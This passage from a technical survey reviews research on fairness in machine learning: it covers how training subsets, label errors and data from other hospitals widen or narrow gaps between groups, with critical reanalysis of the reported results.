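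The search starts from a list of adjustments, one per attribute. To estimate their effect, Gopher takes one step of gradient descent from the original model using the altered records, then calculates how much this step changes the gap. It also uses gradient descent to improve the adjustments. If a record ends up with an impossible value, Gopher moves it to the nearest valid one. A single training step is a crude substitute for retraining, and in the deletion tests it was less accurate than the second-order estimate. Gopher uses it here because influence functions do not fit this kind of optimisation problem.

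### What Gopher found in three datasets

Pradhan and colleagues tested Gopher on three datasets common in fairness research. German Credit covers 1,000 bank customers. The model classifies them as good or bad credit risks, and the groups are people under 45 and people 45 or over. Adult is the census income dataset that Chen and colleagues also used. This version covers about 48,000 people, and the groups are women and men. The last dataset covers 72,548 people whom New York police stopped and questioned. The model predicts whether the police frisked them, and the groups are defined by race.

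The table shows how much the gap in statistical parity fell for the three highest-ranked patterns in each dataset, after deleting the matching records or altering them:

| Dataset | Pattern | Share of training data | Fall after deletion | Fall after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | First | 5.0% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| German Credit | Second | 6.3% | 35.8% | 21.6% |
| German Credit | Third | 5.1% | 14.8% | 5.4% |
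| Adult | First | 9.1% | 13.3% | 13.8% |
| Adult | Second | 14.3% | 19.1% | 0.6% |
| Adult | Third | 7.6% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| Police stops | First | 16.9% | 25.6% | 14.3% |
| Police stops | Second | 13.0% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Police stops | Third | 7.0% | 8.2% | 13.7% |

The first German Credit pattern describes women aged 45 or over, and the second describes men of that age who had repaid all their loans on time. Most people in these subsets were labelled as low risks, so removing them weakened the link between older age and good credit. Nothing in the results indicates that the labels were wrong. The reported percentages are consistent with a training set of 800 records. If so, the first pattern describes only 40 people and the test set contains at most 200. A fall of 55% measured on so few people is quite uncertain.

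In the police data, the patterns mostly matched people from the disadvantaged racial group who were frisked and people from the other group who were not. One pattern matched white people who had appeared to be studying a potential victim but whom the police did not frisk. Altering the records so that these people no longer looked suspicious reduced the gap more than deleting the records did.

The researchers also compared Gopher with a simple decision tree that splits the training data by the influence of individual records. Gopher did much better on German Credit. But on the police data, the tree's best pattern covered 13.2% of the records and reduced the gap by 27%, for an interestingness of 2.0, against 1.5 for Gopher's first pattern. The tree also found the highest-scoring pattern with a neural network on Adult, by a small margin. Gopher's more elaborate search therefore has a clear advantage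 on only one of the three datasets, at least when judged by retraining.

### Household income in the Adult data

One of Gopher's explanations for the gap between women and men in Adult was a group of husbands who worked in the federal government for under 40 hours a week. Earlier studies had found that the dataset records household income for married people and contains more married men than married women, which could explain this result. A model trained on these records learns that married men have high incomes, although their wives may have earned some of that money.

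The alterations fit this account. The highest-ranked Adult pattern in the table is divorced, separated or widowed people aged 45 or over, who tended to have lower recorded incomes. Relabelling them as married reduced the gap by 13.8%, slightly more than deleting them. This makes sense if the model relies on marriage as a sign of high income, because relabelling adds married people with low incomes to the data. But the relabelled records are false, so the change is useful as a test of what the model relies on but not as a repair. A more direct test would replace household incomes with individual ones and retrain the model, which the researchers did not do. Gopher identified relevant records, but people needed outside knowledge of the census to explain what was wrong with them.

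The simplest pattern, "married", never reached the top three, although it covers about 47% of the data and removing it almost eliminates the gap. Pradhan and colleagues attribute its absence to low interestingness, which is responsibility divided by the share of the data covered. But its responsibility is close to 1, so its score should be about 2. The three patterns that Gopher reported for the neural network have lower scores of 1.5, 1.8 and 0.8 when calculated from the retraining results. The search probably ranked "married" too low because it underestimated the pattern's influence.

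Still, a near-zero gap after deleting everyone who is married would not be strong evidence about household income. If most recorded high earners are married, a model trained on the remaining people may rarely predict a high income for anyone. Such a model would have a small statistical parity gap but would miss many high earners of both sexes.

### Errors and running time

On German Credit, the researchers' second-order estimates were generally the closest to the results of retraining. They were most accurate for subsets whose removal changed the model little. They greatly underestimated the effects for the neural network on Adult, as Basu and colleagues had also found for neural networks. These errors affect which patterns Gopher found, but not the falls in the table, which come from actual retraining.

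In a separate test, the researchers planted poisoned records designed to make a model less fair. A standard outlier detector found none of them, because they looked like ordinary data. When the researchers clustered the training data and ranked the clusters by second-order influence, the top two clusters contained almost 70% of the poisoned records. Group influence can therefore help locate bad data, but this test did not evaluate Gopher's search, because it used clusters rather than patterns.

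Gopher took 18 seconds to find the top three patterns on German Credit and 91 seconds on the police data. For the neural network on Adult, it took 56 seconds after about 30 minutes of preparatory calculations. Retraining that network with one subset removed takes over 10 seconds, so Gopher saves time when there are more than about 190 candidates to check, as there usually are. On German Credit, allowing up to six conditions per pattern raised the number of candidates from 29 to 62,955 and the running time to about 25 minutes.

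### Faster and more accurate scores for groups

Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, reduce the computation needed to score large datasets. Their method, GGDA, divides the training set into non-overlapping groups, then computes one gradient for each group's total loss instead of one for each example. It can estimate each group's effect on any smooth property of the model, including some measures of fairness, though the main experiments cover only accuracy and the detection of wrong labels.

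Groups work best when their members affect the model in similar ways. On handwritten digits, the most important random groups of 64 examples contained roughly equal numbers of helpful and harmful examples, whose effects largely cancelled out. When Ley and colleagues instead clustered examples by their gradients, the most important group contained only examples with positive scores. Such clusters have no description, so developers who want an explanation may prefer to group records by hospital or another recorded attribute and accept some loss of accuracy.

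The reported speedups range from about 10 to 50 times. For TracIn, a simple attribution method that leaves out the Hessian, using groups of 1,024 examples cut the running time from 311 to 6.6 seconds on handwritten digits and from 1,043 to 100 seconds on a language task. The loss of accuracy depended on the method and the data. When Ley and colleagues used a version of the influence function to search for mislabelled examples in the same language task, its detection score fell from 0.667 for individual examples to 0.508 for groups of 256, where 0.5 is no better than chance. TracIn lost no accuracy on small photographs, even with the largest groups.

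GGDA saves time but does not solve the problem of similar examples, because with ordinary influence functions a group's score is still the sum of its members' scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction that differs from the one in Gopher. Where Basu and colleagues refine the estimate of how far the parameters move, Heo and colleagues refine the estimate of how the held-out loss responds to that movement:

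change in loss ≈ ∇fᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_fΔ

Here f is the held-out loss, H_f is its Hessian, and Δ is the sum of the estimated parameter changes from removing each example. Every pair of examples contributes to the last term. For similar examples, the contribution is positive if they have the same label, since their effects overlap, and negative if their labels differ.

The researchers retrained models without groups of similar examples, using six combinations of dataset and model. In all six, their estimate had the highest rank correlation with the retraining results, up to 0.67 higher than the plain sum's. The correction by Basu and colleagues was unstable. This suggests that replacing Gopher's estimator could improve it for neural networks, although the replacement would need a separate test on gaps between groups, which are a different target from average loss.

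Ignoring overlap can also lead developers to choose poor training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Across seven tasks, the average score was 57.3 when they picked the examples with the best individual influences, 63.0 when they picked at random, and 66.9 when they corrected for overlap.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *Groups Don't Move as One* that a group's total influence may be near zero because all its members matter little, or because some strongly raise the loss while others strongly lower it. They measure this variation as half the variance of the members' influence scores. They then divide the group into clusters and use a second-order approximation to give each cluster's contribution its own weight. This predicted changes in loss better than the plain sum did, but their benchmark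 was a calculated response close to the original model, so the gain might not carry over to full retraining. For Gopher, this is a reason to look inside a pattern that seems harmless, because two narrower patterns within it may have large and opposite effects on the gap.

Other successors replace influence functions with machine unlearning, which updates a trained model to remove the effect of chosen examples without retraining it from scratch. *Example-based Explanations for Random Forests using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2024) extends a search like Gopher's to random forests, which lack the gradients that influence functions need. *GUDA* (2026) applies unlearning to image-generating diffusion models. It unlearns each group separately from the model trained on all the data, then measures how much worse each resulting model accounts for a given image.

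## Changing labels and recorded attributes

Researchers can also keep all the records and change their contents, usually by adding errors on purpose. They treat the existing labels as correct, flip a known share of them, retrain the model, and compare each group's results with those of a model trained on the original labels. Because the researchers chose which labels to flip, they can attribute any consistent change in the results to those errors.

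### Random errors in training and test labels

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, used this design on three sets of US census records, a set of bank customers and a set of online comments. They flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. In one version they flipped training labels, retrained the model and left the test set unchanged. In the other they kept the model fixed and flipped test labels to simulate an audit with faulty data.

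Their main measure was the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort a group's predictions into ten bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

With both kinds of flips, the percentage change in this error was on average about 1.5 times as large for the smallest group in each dataset as for the largest. Mislabeling 5% of the training data was enough to change the smallest groups' results significantly. In the income task, flipping 10% of the test labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%.

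The researchers suggest that small groups have too few correctly labelled examples left to learn from. That is plausible for training errors, but not for test errors, since the model stays the same. If a share f of the test labels flips at random, a group's accuracy a becomes, on average:

measured accuracy = a + f(1 − 2a)

With a = 0.9 and f = 0.1, measured accuracy falls to 0.82 whatever the group's size. If the model's average confidence is 0.92, the calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.10, a 400% increase. If average confidence is 0.98, the error rises from 0.08 to 0.16, a 100% increase. Part of the difference between groups may therefore come from their starting calibration errors, or from chance in small test samples.

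Training methods designed for noisy labels did not remove the difference between the groups. Adebayo and colleagues tested three of them on small photographs, with 30% of the images in the minority group. The majority group's calibration held up as long as fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, but the minority group's worsened even at low error rates.

Errors in the test labels can also make a growing gap look like a shrinking one. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, trained models to mark the pixels that belong to an object, using 30,000 photographs of faces. They shrank the marked area in the labels for some of the women and left the men's labels unchanged. They scored predictions by dividing the area shared by the prediction and the label by the total area the two cover. When they altered 75% of the women's labels instead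 of 50%, the gap in scores between women and men fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points measured against the altered labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 measured against the original labels. The models had learned to mark too small an area for women, so their predictions agreed better with the altered labels.

Parikh and colleagues looked for such errors without clean labels by comparing each label with confident predictions from models trained on other parts of the data. The suspected error rate stayed near 3% for men. For women, it rose from 3.1% with no altered labels to 9.3% with a quarter altered and 15.0% with half altered. The signal weakened when they altered every woman's label, because the models had learned to predict the altered labels, so this kind of audit can miss errors that affect a whole group.

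### Errors in one group's labels

Random flips affect every group at the same rate, but many real labelling errors are more common in one group. Doctors may, for example, miss a disease more often in women than in men. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* describes an experiment that imitated such errors by relabelling 25% of one group's positive cases as negative and leaving the other group's labels unchanged. For each of 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, the researchers trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on clean labels.

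They expected the harm to depend on separability, meaning how easily a classifier can tell from an image which group the patient belongs to. (The latent separation discussed earlier concerns a model's internal representations.) They measured separability by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which ranged from 0.642 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.986 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. Where the AUC was below 0.9, the errors caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the AUC rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

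The explanation starts from the law of total probability. For an image x, label y and group a:

P(y | x) = sum over groups of P(y | x, a) × P(a | x)

If the image shows which group a person belongs to, P(a | x) is close to 1 for that group, and the model can learn a separate rule for it, errors included. P(a | x) equals the group's share of the data if the image contains no information about the group, and the model then applies the same average rule to everyone.

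Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain kind of image have a disease in both group A and group B, but a quarter of the ill patients in group B are labelled healthy. The recorded rate is then 60% in group A and 45% in group B. If group B makes up 20% of these patients and the model cannot distinguish the groups, it learns a risk of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.57 for both. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies all of these patients as ill. If the model can distinguish the groups, it predicts a risk of 0.45 for those in group B and misses the ones who are ill.

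The experiment cannot establish that 0.9 is a general threshold. All six combinations above it are chest X-rays, and all five below it are images of the skin or retina, so other differences between the datasets could contribute. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested a wider range of data. They flipped between 20% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the gap in sensitivity on unaltered test data:

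| Data and attribute | Separability (AUC) | No flips | 20% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German Credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
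| Reoffending (COMPAS), ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gap grew most where the groups were easiest to tell apart, which supports the explanation. But it also grew significantly for skin type, where separability was just below 0.9, so the harm seems to increase gradually as separability rises.

Ceccon and colleagues also changed separability directly by removing the features most closely related to the group, one at a time, and they repeated the flips. The flips then widened the gap less in both datasets for which they plotted results. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between datasets, although removing features also removes information about the outcome.

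Label errors can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. In the employment, credit and reoffending data, where separability was lowest, flipping the disadvantaged group's labels also lowered sensitivity for the other group. The gap changed less because sensitivity fell for both groups.

Wrong labels can also make extra data less useful. In six of the eight cases with 20% of the positive labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of the training set than when it was included. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that adding data from the disadvantaged group without checking the labels can do more harm than good. The evidence is weak, though, because in five of those six cases the difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

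Label errors can make groups easier to separate in a model's representations. In the face experiment, the distance between the average representations of men and women rose from 7.5 to 19.0 as the share of altered labels among women increased from 0% to 100%, because distinguishing the groups helped the model predict the faulty labels. Separation in a model trained on suspect labels may therefore be an effect of the errors as well as a cause of the harm.

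### Finding the labels that widen a gap

To search for influential labels, Adebayo and colleagues adapted the influence function to a change of label. Let M_g be a smooth measure of the error in group g. In the notation used for deleting examples, the estimated effect of relabelling one example is:

change in M_g ≈ −(1/n) · ∇M_gᵀ H⁻¹ (∇ℓ with the new label − ∇ℓ with the old label)

For logistic regression, the gradient of the loss is (p − y)x, where x is the list of features, y is the label and p is the predicted probability that y is 1. Changing y from 0 to 1 changes the gradient by −x, while deleting the example removes (p − y)x. The estimated effect of flipping a label is therefore 1/|p − y| times that of deleting the example. For an example with y = 1 and p = 0.9, flipping the label has ten times the estimated effect of deletion.

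Because −x does not contain the label, two people with identical records and opposite labels have estimated effects of the same size and opposite sign. Researchers can use the formula to find which label would give group g better results, but this is not direct evidence of which label is true.

To test whether the scores can still locate errors, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels, ranked the examples, and counted how many of the top 50 had flipped labels. They report that their scores did 10% to 40% better than the alternatives. In an additional comparison, the differences were larger still:

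| Share of the top 50 with flipped labels | Census | Credit | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of the label on the group measure | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Influence of the whole example on the group measure | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Training loss | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Picking examples at random would find 10% to 30%, so ranking by loss was no better than chance. The researchers suggest that modern models memorise wrong labels and so have a low loss on them. But these tests used logistic regression with at most 50 features on datasets of over 100,000 examples, and such a model can't memorise its training data. Ranking by loss is normally a reasonable method, so its unexplained poor result here makes the advantage of label influence harder to judge.

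For the repair, they trained a logistic regression on data with 20% of the labels wrong, flipped the 20% of labels with the highest scores, and trained for one more pass through the data. Calibration improved in every group, and most in the smallest. We can't infer from the precision in the top 50 how many of these thousands of changes were corrections. Flipping a correct label can also improve calibration, for instance by offsetting an error elsewhere.

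The paper also presents a theorem that relabelling cannot increase a group's calibration error, but the proof has a gap. It compares upper limits on the error before and after relabelling, and reducing the upper limit does not guarantee a lower error. If the limit falls from 0.10 to 0.08, the error could still rise from 0.03 to 0.05.

### Changing a group, a feature or a label

Changing someone's recorded sex has no effect on a model that never receives sex as an input. It matters only if other parts of the record change too. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, therefore estimate what would happen if a training example had a different value of some concept, and they carry the change through to the variables that depend on it. A concept can be the label, the sensitive attribute or another recorded attribute. They define its influence as:

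concept influence = gap with the original example − gap after replacing it with the altered one and retraining

A positive value means that the replacement narrows the gap. They estimate it with an influence function, using the difference between the gradients of the original and altered examples. Each type of concept needs its own way of producing the altered example:

- To change a label, they replace it and leave everything else alone, because they assume that nothing else in the record depends on it.
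- To change the sensitive attribute, they use a generative model that learns to turn typical records from one group into typical records from the other while altering each as little as possible. The original prediction model then supplies a new label.
- To change another attribute, such as age in a photograph, they follow the same procedure with the groups defined by that attribute.

Yao and Liu stress that this is an approximation and not causal inference. If women in the data have lower-paid jobs, the generative model will give a "male" version of a woman's record a better-paid job, whether or not sex caused the difference. The new labels are also a weak point because they come from the model whose unfairness Yao and Liu want to explain. For photographs, the generated changes were too small to affect fairness much, so Yao and Liu used the most similar real photograph from the other group.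 That amounts to swapping one training image for another, which changes the groups' shares of the data.

They tested the method on artificial data, COMPAS, Adult and celebrity photographs, replacing the most influential examples and retraining ten times. Gaps in the rate of positive answers and in sensitivity shrank considerably, as did the average of the gaps in sensitivity and in false positive rates. Changing labels worked well on the real data but not on the artificial data, whose labels were clean. When they added errors to between 5% and 25% of the artificial labels, relabelling the top 10% of examples left a gap in positive answers of 0.05% to 6.5%, compared with 12.4% when the labels were clean. This suggests that relabelling helps more when there are errors to correct, but the figures cover only the gap after relabelling, and the random errors may have already reduced it before then.

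They also planted three different problems in the Adult data, where the original gap in positive answers was 16.1%:

| Planted problem | Gap afterwards | Concept changed in the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, at rates that depend on sex and income | 49.6% | Label |
| Wrong labels, with race also set to white | 61.4% | Race |
| Many extra copies of high-earning men | 42.6% | Sex |

In the first two cases, the examples with the highest influence were mostly ones the researchers had tampered with. In the third, they were almost all men. Repairing or removing these examples improved fairness. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because more than a third of all labels were wrong, with error rates from 15% to 55%, so random guesses would often have been right. The researchers also chose a suitable concept for each problem in advance. They did not test, for example, whether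 changing labels would have closed the gap caused by the extra men, so the method may find a repair that works without identifying which of several possible causes is present.

A repair that depends on group records can work less well when those records are wrong. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) describes a method that uses group records to compress a training set into a few fair synthetic examples. On one set of face photographs, a combined measure of the gaps between groups in sensitivity and false positive rate rose from 15.7% to 38.5% when half of the group records were wrong.

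### Counterfactual datasets

Researchers can also ask how few labels they would have to change to reverse one person's prediction. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) define a counterfactual dataset as a copy of the training set, with at most m labels flipped, that changes a chosen person's prediction when the model is retrained on it. Checking every possible set of flips is rarely feasible, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 10,000.

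Their search works as follows:

1. Select the labels that might plausibly be biased, such as those of people from the same group with the same outcome.
2. Score each one with a linear regression. There, the prediction for a person is a weighted sum of all the training labels, z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + …, and the weights depend only on the features. If an example's weight is 0.03, changing its label from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 0.03.
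3. Score each example again by how closely it resembles the person inside the neural network, measured by the share of hidden units that are on or off for both. Units near the output count for more.
4. Average the two scores, flip the label at the top of the ranking, and retrain. If the prediction does not change, flip more labels or try other highly ranked ones, up to the limit.

On three small datasets, Kim and colleagues tried flipping each candidate label on its own to find every person whose prediction one flip could reverse. There were 65 such people out of 313. The search found 61 of them, while choosing labels at random found 31 and choosing the most similar records found 28. On four larger datasets, with up to 0.1% of the labels flipped, the search reversed the prediction for 9% to 22% of the people tested, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% for the two simpler methods.

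The search took about 4 seconds per person on a dataset of 389 students and 196 seconds on Adult, nearly all of it for retraining. Kim and colleagues left influence functions out of the comparison because they took between one and 70 hours per person on the student data. Those times are probably due more to the software than to the method, because the network has about 2,300 parameters and a computer can invert a matrix of that size in seconds.

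The researchers fixed the random seed, so they did not measure how often a new seed alone would reverse the same predictions. Some of these people may be close to the decision boundary. But chance can't explain all the reversals, because on the German Credit data, changing the first label in the ranking was enough to reverse the prediction in 20 cases, compared with 4 for a random label.

A counterfactual dataset shows that a decision depended on a few labels, which could help someone contest the decision, but it doesn't show that those labels were wrong. It also concerns only one person at a time. To learn about a gap between groups, researchers would have to compare how often changing a few labels reverses a decision in each group.

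### Real errors and correct labels

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that real label errors may do less damage than random flips. They may also do more, since a model can average out random errors but will learn consistent ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares different kinds of error in image data. The researchers removed the labels that their method flagged as wrong and retrained, then repeated this with the same number of random deletions. All figures are percentages:

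| Images and source of errors | Removed | Truly wrong among removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random flips | 19.3 | 98.2 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, worst human labels | 29.8 | 97.5 | 72.1 | 89.1 | 73.0 |
| Food, 40% random flips | 40.2 | 92.7 | 69.1 | 86.3 | 68.0 |
| Food, labels from the web | 14.2 | 72.6 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 79.9 |

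Human errors in CIFAR-10 were about as easy to find as random ones, but errors in food labels from the web were harder to find. Removing the web errors also raised accuracy much less, though partly because the web data probably contained fewer errors. A detection method that works on planted errors may therefore do worse on real ones, depending on where they come from.

Experimenters can make planted errors more realistic by concentrating them in particular groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test that corrupts up to 60% of the labels in minority groups and none elsewhere. It also points out that Waterbirds already contains mislabelled photographs, so even a standard benchmark's original labels cannot be assumed correct. If 10% of the labels are already wrong and a researcher flips 20% of all labels at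 random, 26% end up wrong rather than 30%, because a tenth of the flips correct labels that were wrong.

Repairing labels is harder than corrupting them because somebody has to know the right answer. Parikh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by choosing a group whose labels they trust. Their model learns each group's labelling style, then applies the trusted group's style to everyone. With half of the women's labels altered, this cut the true gap from 5.5 to 0.5 percentage points, and with all of them altered, from 21.0 to 8.9. Selecting the trusted group automatically, based on lower loss early in training, left gaps of 4.2 and 16.1 points. A low loss may only mean that a group's images are easier. Trusting the wrong group would spread that group's errors to everyone, so the researchers recommend that an expert check the labels first.

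## Adding data from other sources

Correcting labels doesn't add patients to a small group. Developers have usually already used all of their own hospital's records for that group, so more have to come from another hospital, which may have different scanners, sicker patients or other ways of recording a diagnosis. Adding these records tends to lower the error because the training set is larger, but it also shifts the training distribution away from the patients the model will serve. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied when this shift outweighs the benefit of more data.

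Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records whose distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from that of its future patients. It adds 3,000 records from another hospital, whose distribution is at a distance of 0.5 from that of the same patients. The training set is now four times as large. If distances average in proportion to the number of records, its distance from the future patients has also quadrupled, to 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4.

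Most measures of distance do not average so neatly. For f-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the distance of the combined data can be lower than the weighted average by some amount c. Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source cannot bring the training data closer to the target if:

distance(new source) − c · n/m ≥ distance(combined data)

The total number of records is n, and m of them come from the new source. With one existing source, the proof is short. Let a = m/n. By the definition of c, (1 − a) · distance(old) + a · distance(new) = distance(combined) + c. Multiplying the condition by a gives a · distance(new) ≥ a · distance(combined) + c. Subtracting this inequality from the equation gives (1 − a) · distance(old) ≤ (1 − a) · distance(combined), so the old data was at least as close to the target as the combined data.

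A greater distance between the outside source and the target raises the theoretical upper limit on the error, but the extra data may still lower the actual error. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that adding examples from a single outside source can lower the error on the target up to some number of examples, then raise it as more are added. So even if a small trial batch helps, adding the rest may not.

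### When the hospital becomes a clue

Adding training data from another hospital can harm a model's performance even if the model will serve that hospital's patients too. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, and nine labels such as pneumonia. For each label and each pair of collections, they compared a model trained on one collection with a model trained on both. They tested both models on images from both collections, divided into four groups by hospital and whether the label applied, and recorded the worst group's accuracy.

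Adding data from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%). When the researchers kept the combined training set the same size as the original, that share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the other comparisons had come from having more images.

Compton and colleagues blame differences in how common each disease was. For example, 6.8% of the images in one collection are labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in another. Combining the data therefore makes the hospital useful for predicting the label. Networks can also recognise the source easily. A central patch of 8 × 8 pixels was enough for a network to tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

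To check whether models used this clue, the researchers considered a rule that predicts disease for every patient at the hospital where it is more common and no disease for every patient at the other. The rule is right about ill patients at the first hospital and healthy patients at the second, and wrong about everyone else. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the patients the rule gets right and fell for those it gets wrong. A model that had only become less likely to predict disease would have improved on healthy patients at both hospitals and got worse on ill patients at both. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the models relied on which hospital a patient came from.

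The researchers then discarded healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the disease was equally common in both. This improved 45 of the 47 harmful cases, as expected if the link between hospital and disease was the problem. But the two-hospital model then beat the one-hospital model in only 33 of them. Where adding the second hospital had already helped, balancing made performance worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it threw data away. Many of these models were poor to begin with, with a median worst-group accuracy of 0.36 for an enlarged heart and 0.16 for pneumonia.

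### Twelve hospitals with intensive care units

Shen and colleagues tested adding data from other hospitals, using records from 12 American hospitals and models that predict which intensive care patients will die. The effect depended on the pair of hospitals. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

Their best measure for choosing a source in advance came from a classifier trained to tell two hospitals' records apart, which it can do more confidently when the hospitals differ more. Across all pairs, this score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained on one hospital's patients was used at the other. The correlation is statistically significant but accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Differences in the patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with the change in AUC.

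At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But the data from the similar hospitals also lowered worst-group accuracy from 0.750 to 0.500. At hospital 443, adding data from similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the drop at hospital 199, which is likely, since its records include only 42 Black patients and three Asian patients out of 2,529.

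Tan and colleagues used the same 12 hospitals to study ethnic groups. They trained logistic regression models, boosted trees and LSTMs, which are neural networks for sequences. The baseline training set had 1,000 patients, and they added either 1,000 patients from another hospital or only that hospital's patients from one ethnic group. They tested each model on 400 patients from the target hospital. As a control, they trained on 2,000 patients from the target hospital.

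The table shows how adding the best, median and worst source changed accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the target hospitals:

| Added source | Black patients | Patients recorded as "Other" | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

Chance could produce much of this spread in the smaller groups. The highest of 11 or 12 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. If added data had no effect, but measured accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the best source would appear to add about 4 points and the worst to subtract about 4, which is almost exactly the result for Black patients.

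Variation of that size is plausible. In six of the 12 hospitals, a test set of 400 would contain fewer than 30 Black patients, so one patient would change the group's accuracy by more than 3 points. At hospital 199, it would contain about seven, so one patient would change it by about 14 points. Tan and colleagues averaged over five splits of the data, which should reduce the noise, but probably not enough to make the results for such hospitals reliable. The figures for white patients are more reliable, since even the hospital with the smallest share of white patients would have about 170 in its test set.

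Adding more patients from the target hospital, which was the control, generally helped, but adding patients from at least one other hospital usually appeared to help more. This comparison favours the other hospitals because it compares the control's single result with the best of 11.

### Three rules for choosing a source

Tan and colleagues tested three rules that a developer might use to help a particular group:

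- Choose the source where the group makes up the largest share of patients.
- Choose the source with the most patients from the group.
- Choose the source whose patients from the group most resemble those at the target hospital, using the score from Shen and colleagues.

With logistic regression and boosted trees, none of the three quantities correlated significantly with the change in the group's accuracy. With the LSTM, all three predicted gains for Black patients, but not for the other groups. The researchers conclude that the rules are unreliable.

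That is sound advice for someone choosing a hospital, but similarity may still matter. The researchers tested the similarity rule separately for each target hospital, which leaves about 11 sources per test. With so few points, a correlation is significant only if its magnitude exceeds about 0.6, so these tests would usually miss a correlation of −0.30, which Shen and colleagues found across all the pairs. Both studies are therefore compatible with a real effect that is too weak to help much in choosing a source.

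Tan and colleagues repeated the experiments with records from a hospital in Boston, treating elective, urgent and emergency admissions as three sources. When they added emergency patients to the training data for urgent care, accuracy rose 1.6 points for white patients but fell 4.2 points for Black patients and 1.8 points for Hispanic patients. However, the urgent care records include only 17 Black and 16 Hispanic patients.

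The paper also presents these records as confirmation that a group's share and number of patients do not predict its gains. But the tables behind this claim list accuracy changes under the wrong groups, such as those for Black patients under Asian patients and those for Hispanic patients under Black patients. The table for adding a single group's patients also repeats the accuracy changes from the experiment that added whole sources. The correlations calculated from these tables therefore cannot confirm the claim.

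### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues propose that base rates matter more than similarity. They define a group's mean discrepancy as the difference, ignoring its sign, between the share of patients the model predicts to be positive and the share who really are. Let FP be the number of false positives, FN the number of false negatives and n the number of patients in the group. Each false positive adds one to the predicted total and each false negative takes one away, so:

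mean discrepancy = |FP − FN| / n

1 − accuracy = (FP + FN) / n

The difference between two counts cannot exceed their sum, and therefore:

accuracy ≤ 1 − mean discrepancy

For example, suppose 10 of 100 patients die and a model predicts four deaths, two of them correctly. It has two false positives and eight false negatives. The discrepancy is 0.06, so accuracy can be at most 0.94, but it is 0.90. Another model predicts ten deaths and gets all of them wrong. Its discrepancy is zero, but its accuracy is only 0.80. Removing the discrepancy raises the maximum possible accuracy but does not necessarily make the model more accurate.

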